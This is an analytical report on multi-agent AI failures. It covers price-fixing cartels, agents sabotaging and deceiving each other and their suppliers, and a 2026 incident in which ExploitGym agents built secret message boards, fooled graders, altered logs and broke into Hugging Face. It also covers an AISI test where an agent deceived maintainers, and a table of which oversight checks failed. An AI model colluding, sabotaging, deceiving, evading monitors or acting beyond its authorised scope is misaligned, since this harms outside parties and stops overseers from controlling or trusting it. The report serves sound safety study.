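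This resembles the earlier example of ten agents that share a service, except that the real agents far more than doubled their requests. Anthropic attributes the flood to agents thinking alike, but incentives could equally explain it, as in that example. An experiment with copies of one model can't separate the two explanations. More variety among the agents would help if sameness is the cause, while a limit on requests would help in either case. The 117 accepted jobs are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic reports them for a single run and doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood.

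Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but communication is not always enough. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, players do well if they all cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the others. When agents played a repeated version and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same time, and lowered their rewards.

### Sellers stop competing

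A test of a single seller can't reveal collusion, because the seller has nobody to collude with. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and the one with the lowest price gets the customers. Every agent bought the product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit.

If sellers meet only once, economic theory predicts that they undercut each other until the price is close to 10. If they meet many times, an agreement can be profitable. Suppose eight sellers agree on a high price and share a profit of 80 per round, or 10 each. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of the 80 once, but earns nothing more if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more if more than eight rounds remain, or more than three rounds if there are only three sellers.

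When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this matching as collusion too.

The evidence for the second result is weaker. Sellers that compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, at or near cost, so it matters how far the matching prices were above the cost of 10. Anthropic does not report this or the number of games it ran. The study of German petrol stations is more convincing evidence of silent collusion because it measured the margins. There is less doubt about collusion through the private channel because the agents put their agreement in writing.

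Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, has run a different kind of market. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives one model a simulated vending machine to run for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They usually come from different developers, so Arena can show how different developers' models interact, which a group of Claude copies can't.

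Collusion in Arena fell and then rose again as the models changed. In an early game that Futurism described, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that pushed the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and that it also made less money. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

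A game from July 2026 shows how fragile these agreements can be. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 sold drinks on the same simulated San Francisco street. They could email each other under human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which ones. Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that each model paid $1.50 a bottle and that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the new price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for breaking the agreement. Management answered every message by saying that it might or might not act, and it never acted.

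Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other without colluding, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three did deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. But an agent can cheat a supplier without any rivals present, so a test of one model could catch this.

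The mix of developers is only one of several possible reasons for the difference between the two experiments, so they do not establish that mixing developers protects customers. In Сизов's account, the aim in Arena is to earn more than the other models. A price floor that helps every seller equally does not help anyone win, so a model has a strong reason to agree to one and then undercut it. Anthropic's sellers only had to maximize their own profit, which makes a lasting agreement more attractive. The two experiments also used different models and different markets.

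The models may also behave differently because they detect that they are in a simulation. The Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 treated the single-player test as a possible simulation for the whole year. It recalled details from the published paper on the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders. If a model treats its customers as imaginary, its prices may be a poor guide to what it would charge real ones.

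### Facts that only one member has

Groups of agents can also make worse decisions than one agent with the same information. Anthropic tested this with a *hidden profile*, a design from research on human groups. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the wrong candidate. Each agent also knows something that the others don't, and these private facts show that the other candidate is the right choice. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

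A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, got about 85% right over 400 trials. Groups of the other models got between 17% and 36%, worse than a coin toss, because the facts that all members shared favored the wrong answer and discussion did not correct this. This is one of the cleanest comparisons between a group and an individual, since both had the same model and the same total information. Human groups fail in much the same way. They talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and a person who knows something that contradicts the others either doesn't mention it or gives up once the others agree.

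Giving more weight to what colleagues say would help a group of agents use its hidden facts, but another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that it would also make a liar more effective. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle notice the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Agents need to judge whom to trust about what. People rely on reputations, courts and peer review to do this.

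Agreement between agents can also be weaker evidence than it appears. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents, two of them running on Claude Opus 4.6, their own computers, email accounts and access to a chat service, then let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. In one test, a researcher wrote to both Claude agents claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the message, and one praised the other for good redundancy. But both had confirmed their owner's identity through the same chat account that had supposedly been taken over. If the warning had been true, both would have been wrong, so the second agent's agreement added almost no evidence.

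These agents spread both good and bad practices by communicating with each other. In one case, an outsider gained influence over an agent's instructions, and the agent shared the source of those instructions with a second agent without being asked. In another, a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, read each other's, and began to discuss the request, though nobody had told them to compare notes. The agent that had refused warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the other agreed to stop complying. Testing each agent alone would have missed these exchanges.

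In the study's longest interaction, two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told each of them to answer whatever the other posted. They used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is very little for nine days. More notably, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked, and one of them set up a task to check for new messages indefinitely. The idea for the test came from an earlier scare, when an owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly and shut one of them down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner could not tell whether the agents were acting by themselves, even in a small laboratory with six agents.

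Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and many of the worst failures, such as handing private emails to strangers, involved only one agent and a persuasive person.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different new programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use.

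Any one of these agents would presumably have done its job without trouble alone. Together, they soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. With every model tested, agents went on to sabotage each other's work and hide what they were doing. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, and each agent was pursuing its assigned task.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction in their instructions and asked for a person to decide.

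This is strong evidence that better models can fix some group failures without a group-level remedy. But the 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent took control by force and only later gave it back. On a real company's server, the agent might have done damage by then.

Agents also tried to manipulate some truces. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to get caught. The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for, even though the decision belonged to the users.

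Anthropic's results suggest that cooperation and capability are related, though more capable models do not always cooperate better. Anthropic itself draws the stronger conclusion that the two are separate qualities. The most capable model came first in the conflict test, in the hidden-profile test and in spotting lies, which would be unlikely if cooperation and capability were unrelated. But when models chose force, the more capable ones shut out their rivals faster.

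Another experiment supports Anthropic's caution. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but conflicts between the changes kept most of them out of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by having each agent stay in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-priced line, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Capability seems to help agents cooperate, but a developer can't assume that more capable agents will do so automatically.

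### How much more can a group do?

If a group can do much more than one agent, a test of one agent will underestimate what a deployment could do. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently, each on its own section of code, found 21.

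The group did far more work than the independent agents, so it was not 13 times as good at finding flaws. It used 27 million tokens, against their 6.5 million. It could also look anywhere in the 15 projects, while Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that core.

| | Cooperating | Independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
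| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Tokens used (millions) | 27 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

Adjusting for tokens used reduces the group's advantage from nearly 13 times to 3, and counting only flaws in the core code reduces it further, to about 1.5. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that measure. The last figure is somewhat unfair to the group because it includes all 27 million of its tokens, even those spent outside the core, but ignoring the flaws found elsewhere would be equally misleading. The group's freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find may explain much of its success. Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom. They might have caught up, or they might all have searched the same places, as agents that think alike tend to do.

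Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the group search added more to the independent search than the independent search added to it. The independent agents found 21 flaws, and the group had missed only nine of them.

Cooperation led the agents to build their own tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such groups to eventually do better than independent agents. So far, its experiment suggests that cooperation helps modestly and that running more agents for longer in more places helps much more. A developer that tests one agent on a small budget could miss both effects.

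### Groups that mix models

Nearly all of these groups were copies of one model. Shen and colleagues compared each model with teams of itself, Anthropic's groups were all Claude, and each chat server in *Agents of Chaos* used a single model. Copies make an experiment easier to interpret, because any difference must come from the group. But an agent that negotiates with a supplier or shares a public service will often deal with models from other developers, which have different training, instructions and histories.

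Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than its own did, though still less than people would. It is hard to say whether the added variety would make things better or worse. Eighteen agents are less likely to pick the same branch name if they run on five different models. But the similarity that produced the duplicate names may also have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach a truce, since each faced two opponents as ready for one as it was. If a Mythos 5 agent instead faced two copies of Opus 4.6, which often settled matters by force, we can't tell from the 98% figure whether it would persuade them to agree to a truce or be locked out before it could propose one.

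Shen and colleagues also built consultancies in which they told only some of the agents to ignore ethics. Even a few of these agents lowered the whole organization's ethics score, without a matching gain for the business. The best-performing organizations, whether they leaned towards ethics or profit, contained only one kind of agent. This is weak evidence that a few badly behaved agents could have a disproportionate effect in groups that mix different models. But these agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, so the result may not carry over.

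Vending-Bench Arena mixes models from different developers, but only a few at a time and over a handful of games. Anthropic's largest group had 80 agents, all of which worked for the same operator and knew they were in a group. The 1,200 agents that came to act together in 2026 were supposed to be isolated from each other.

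## How did 1,200 isolated agents come to act together in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent is given a program with a known security flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. Each agent had its own task and sealed environment. But about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

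Two accounts of the incident came out in August. A technical report by OpenAI traces the events back to the spring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did between June 26 and July 13, and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two accounts largely agree on the order of events but differ on what the agents were after and how far they succeeded.

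### From a note in May to an attack in July

On May 12, during a training run, an agent lacked a file that its task required, so it left the first message: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like it the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

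On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test took control of an internal OpenAI service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents had improvised a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents kept going for another week, until their heavy traffic brought the service down on July 4.

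The outage set off another alert, and this time OpenAI acted. On July 5 and 6, it took the service offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used and installed a fresh copy, which erased the board. The clean-up was partial because it didn't change the models. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or grasp its significance, even though responders had identified it on June 27.

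Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had set up new boards. Three hours after the first message on the busiest board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Early on July 11, an agent got a first result against Hugging Face, and another agent reproduced it and reported it on the board. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By July 13, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack had already largely subsided by then. A large share of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

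OpenAI did not notice the attack while it lasted. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about a later break-in, this time into OpenAI's own systems, finally led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff connected the two incidents on July 20.

### Why the agents joined

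Most of the tasks that led agents to the board may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents were also more likely to join if OpenAI let them reason for longer, which gave them more time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

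Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the benchmark's designers, who think that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted the tasks for which no model had produced a correct answer, and its scoring did not check how agents got their answers. Some of the "solved" tasks may have been solved only by cheating.

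Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected a grader to read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. Fooling this grader became their main project. Hundreds of them spent days on it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

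OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because an AI system sorted the agents, nobody checked the results carefully, and the two aims often overlapped. The accounts also disagree about the outcome. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, which is true of the break-in. But Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13 the agents still had no general way to fool the grader, which was what most of them wanted from the break-in.

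Training had probably prepared the agents to cooperate. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. These shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to join, since they also depend on how many of each OpenAI launched. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Its models can use an official tool to start helper agents and share work with them, which often helps them succeed in training.

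After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had occasionally worked together without the tool, through their own channels, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised messages stayed about equally common, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Cheating on tasks also rose.

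The explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI does not report training a similar model without the collaboration exercises to see whether it would still seek out other agents. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle the matter either, because their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Deference to peers is the hardest cause to measure. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its assignment but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like peer pressure, but it is unclear how common that was. Among the 100 agents from the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the grader, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. Most of these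 agents were also copies of one model, with the same problem and the same news. Many might have made the same choice regardless of what the others did, as the Claude agents did when 18 of 30 picked the same branch name.

Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already strayed from their task, and does not show that an ordinary agent would respond the same way to an invitation.

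The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data, and a second agent vetoed this as manipulation, although both were probably involved in the much more serious attack on Hugging Face. No agent tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, but they thought it was someone else's job or saw no easy way to do it. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead.

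### Giving up a task for the group

An organisation that nobody had designed quickly formed on the board. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent took over the research of the agent that had posted the first message. The new agent had a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the new agent.

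Agents then developed other customs, such as claiming ownership of jobs, asking each other to hold off and vetoing plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages so that others could verify them. These customs did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One early volunteer announced a test that might crash its own run and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, an agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had nothing to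 lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent agreed at the end of its reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Many volunteers thought they were giving up very little, because they expected the imagined grader to find traces of earlier cheating in their records and fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one of these experiments still expected to pass, and it called off its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer. The altruism was limited but real, since agents routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

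A test of one agent could not have revealed this behaviour, because a lone agent has no group to give up its task for. Even during the incident, a reviewer who saw only one volunteer's actions might have mistaken its run for an ordinary crash, even though the run had produced information the group wanted.

It's less certain how much the group gained from working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even in a very long run, but they say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, cooperation brought only a modest advantage after accounting for the extra work. Anderson expects cooperation to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and each can build on what the others find.

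### What the usual checks did

OpenAI had most of the usual checks in some form. The table sorts them by what went wrong. A check was *blind* if it was running but could not detect the behaviour that mattered, and *ignored* if people had the warning or the means to act but did not use them.

| Check | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Present but blind | Training rewarded some cheating and unauthorised collaboration, which OpenAI measured only after the incident |
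| Ability tests | Present but blind | ExploitGym scored each agent separately and did not check how it got its answer |
| Isolation | Present but blind | The controls were aimed at each agent's access to the internet and overlooked contact between agents |
| Filters on dangerous requests | Absent | OpenAI switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Absent | OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding work |
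| Security monitoring | Ignored in June, blind in July | Staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, and no alert exposed the attack of July 11 to 13 |
| Shutdown | Present and ignored | OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27 but let it run until the outage of July 4, resumed testing on July 7 and began to disable ExploitGym altogether only on July 19 |

The June 27 decision is the hardest to blame on single-model oversight. The responders had identified the right test, knew that its agents were communicating and could have stopped it. OpenAI attributes the decision to such behaviour not fitting the usual categories of safety or security incident, and concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

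The July clean-up is a better example of a check that was too narrow. The responders found and competently dealt with an unauthorised account, unauthorised software and a weakness in a service. That would have been enough against a single intruder, but the cause was a tendency that thousands of agents shared, and within two days the agents rebuilt what the clean-up had erased.

Some agents altered parts of their own records, and the two accounts differ on how well this worked. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined, whereas OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

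### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they valued at about $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in at OpenAI, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

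They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 agents' records, which OpenAI had selected. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 records and covered more than 90% of the activity on the board. To check this coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and found a likely sender for 99 of them.

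Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysis agents lying but can't rule it out. The findings about motives therefore deserve less confidence than the message counts, which are fairly solid.

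### A limit of single-model oversight, or a lack of it?

OpenAI did not apply single-model oversight in full, so the incident can't show that such oversight fails when fully applied. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour. It also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not test either claim because safeguards were outside their remit.

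The argument from product safeguards is stronger for some safeguards than for others. OpenAI's filters would have flagged the ExploitGym runs, but they would presumably have flagged the honest agents too, because they look for dangerous cybersecurity work, which is exactly what ExploitGym asks for. A second safeguard, in OpenAI's coding product, is more selective. Another model can review risky actions before an agent carries them out, and in preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on.

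OpenAI also repeated the benchmark with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is a large improvement, but the result is for single agents, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a group. If each agent decided independently, a 100-fold drop would reduce 700 attackers to about 7. But in fact one agent found a way in and hundreds followed, so 7 might have been enough to start an attack. It's also possible that with so few agents willing to break the rules, the board would never have grown and none would have attacked anything.

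The claim about monitoring is the most persuasive. An alarm more than a day before the break-in would have come by July 10, and by then agents had been writing openly about the board for at least a day. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned when it found the messages. Even earlier, on May 8, four days before the first note, an agent with an impossible task tried by itself to get around the limits on its internet access. A monitor that read each run separately could have caught both the writing about the board and this earlier attempt.

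But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, often without mentioning it in its reasoning. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's current monitoring examines actions as well as reasoning, which should help. However, OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the same system would have raised.

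The June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack, so an earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly establish that an alarm is false.

Responders relying on a monitor that reads runs separately would have seen many agents cheating on a test, which is common and sounds minor. They would not have seen that one agent's assignments had reached nearly a third of the others, or that most agents on the board had switched to a new target within a few hours. If they had stopped only the agents that triggered alarms, those agents' messages would have stayed in place for the rest to find. OpenAI could still have ended the whole test, as it eventually did, but would have had less reason to think this necessary.

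On this evidence, OpenAI could have detected the trouble, and probably prevented the attack, with its existing single-model methods. Those methods would have been much less useful for recognising how far the group had developed, and testing one agent could not have predicted that development.

### A smaller case at the AI Security Institute

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out, AISI had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

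In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Here, too, the runs were not independent. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. Anderson counts this as coordination across runs, though it was much looser than at OpenAI, since AISI describes no assignments or division of work. Still, the first agent continued to influence later runs after its own had ended. The same had happened at OpenAI on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

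AISI's checks also had familiar gaps. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour, and OpenAI could have done roughly the same on June 27.

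Impossible tasks explain only part of what the agents did. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it doesn't yet know when or how fully they understood that their targets were real.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. A milder version of that combination appeared at AISI within the same month, mostly with another developer's model, so it may not be very rare. But most of the unauthorised actions at AISI came from one agent's sustained effort, and a monitor following that agent's run in real time could have stopped them.

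## Why do rogue agents escape checks made on a model?

AISI could end its incident within an hour because it had started every run and could stop them all. Other rogue agents may be harder to detect or stop. An agent can run on machines that its developer doesn't control, or on a model that nobody has tested for release. It can also pass tests and still misbehave in use. Stopping one agent also leaves other copies of the same model running.

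### Four kinds of rogue activity

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often lump together. *Breaking in* means getting into a system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *Breaking out* means getting past the controls meant to contain the agent. In a *full escape*, the model would run somewhere beyond its developer's reach. In *insider infiltration*, an AI system would work against an organisation that had given it access.

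Break-ins and breakouts by AI agents have both happened more than once. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. According to *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that some of its agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete their tasks. In October, Sourbut considered full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

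The four types need different responses. A developer whose agent has broken into another company can still switch the agent off, but not after a full escape. Sourbut worries that without such distinctions people will overreact to some incidents and underreact to others.

The closest evidence on insider infiltration comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the role of research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project lead had decided to run an experiment despite the agent's objection. In 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment 19 times and hid the interference 11 times. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. These rates don't indicate how often a model would sabotage a real laboratory,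 because the researchers searched for a scenario that would produce failures and refined it partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results do show that at least one widely used model can repeatedly sabotage an experiment under the right conditions.

### The argument over the word

Techdirt calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that suits headlines but makes it harder to understand what happened. Higgins objects that the word excuses companies from responsibility. On this view, AI can't act independently, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from entering outside servers. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar complaint that the agents in a case involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do."

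Higgins is right that the company remains responsible, but an action isn't permitted just because nobody prohibited it. A cleaning firm doesn't have to tell its staff to stay out of the house next door. The complaint in Fortune also doesn't apply to the AISI incident, since nobody had told an agent to deceive the maintainers of a public software project.

An agent can also do harm without bad intentions. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) points out that people always leave things out when they state a goal. Someone asked to fetch a coffee knows not to snatch a cup from a stranger, so nobody mentions it. An AI system may find a similarly unacceptable way to meet its goal and count it as a solution.

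A neutral description would therefore name the operator, what the agent did and the limit it crossed, without guessing what the agent wanted. For example: "During a test run by OpenAI, agents entered another company's systems without permission." AISI and Anthropic use the term "unsanctioned actions", which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains as actions beyond the intended scope of the test. "Rogue", as defined earlier, is shorthand for the same thing.

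The agent's reasoning still matters, because the remedy depends on it. AISI later recreated its incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Clearer instructions could help an agent that has misunderstood its limits, but they will probably do less for one that can state the harm correctly and still causes it.

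### Where custody ends

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the idea of a *rogue deployment*, in which a model runs without its developer's safeguards. One form is a copy on hardware that the developer doesn't control. The developer can't read that copy's reasoning, filter its requests or shut it down. Alignment training is the only usual check that stays with the copy, because its effects are in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them.

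Openly released weights create the same situation without any escape. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and each of them decides whether to monitor it. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly and accurately, but if it finds a dangerous flaw a month after release, it can't make anyone install a corrected version.

Some agents fall between a model on its developer's servers and an escaped one, because somebody set them up but nobody seems to take responsibility for them. Lynch and colleagues cite a well-known case involving OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. An OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer, which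 Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision.

Somebody must have installed this agent, but the maintainer couldn't tell whom to complain to. Rejecting the code didn't stop the agent, and blocking its account on one site wouldn't have stopped it from writing on another. If the agent used a model hosted by a company, that company could have cut it off, but only after working out which customer was responsible. A test before release could have shown that the model would write such an article, but not whether anyone would be there to stop the agent.

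One article by one agent is a small harm, and we can't infer from one case how common such agents are. The case matters because custody failed in a very ordinary way, without the agent having to break out of anything.

### Models that never reach a release test

Tests before release come too late for a model already in use inside the company that built it. Almost all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release test was required.

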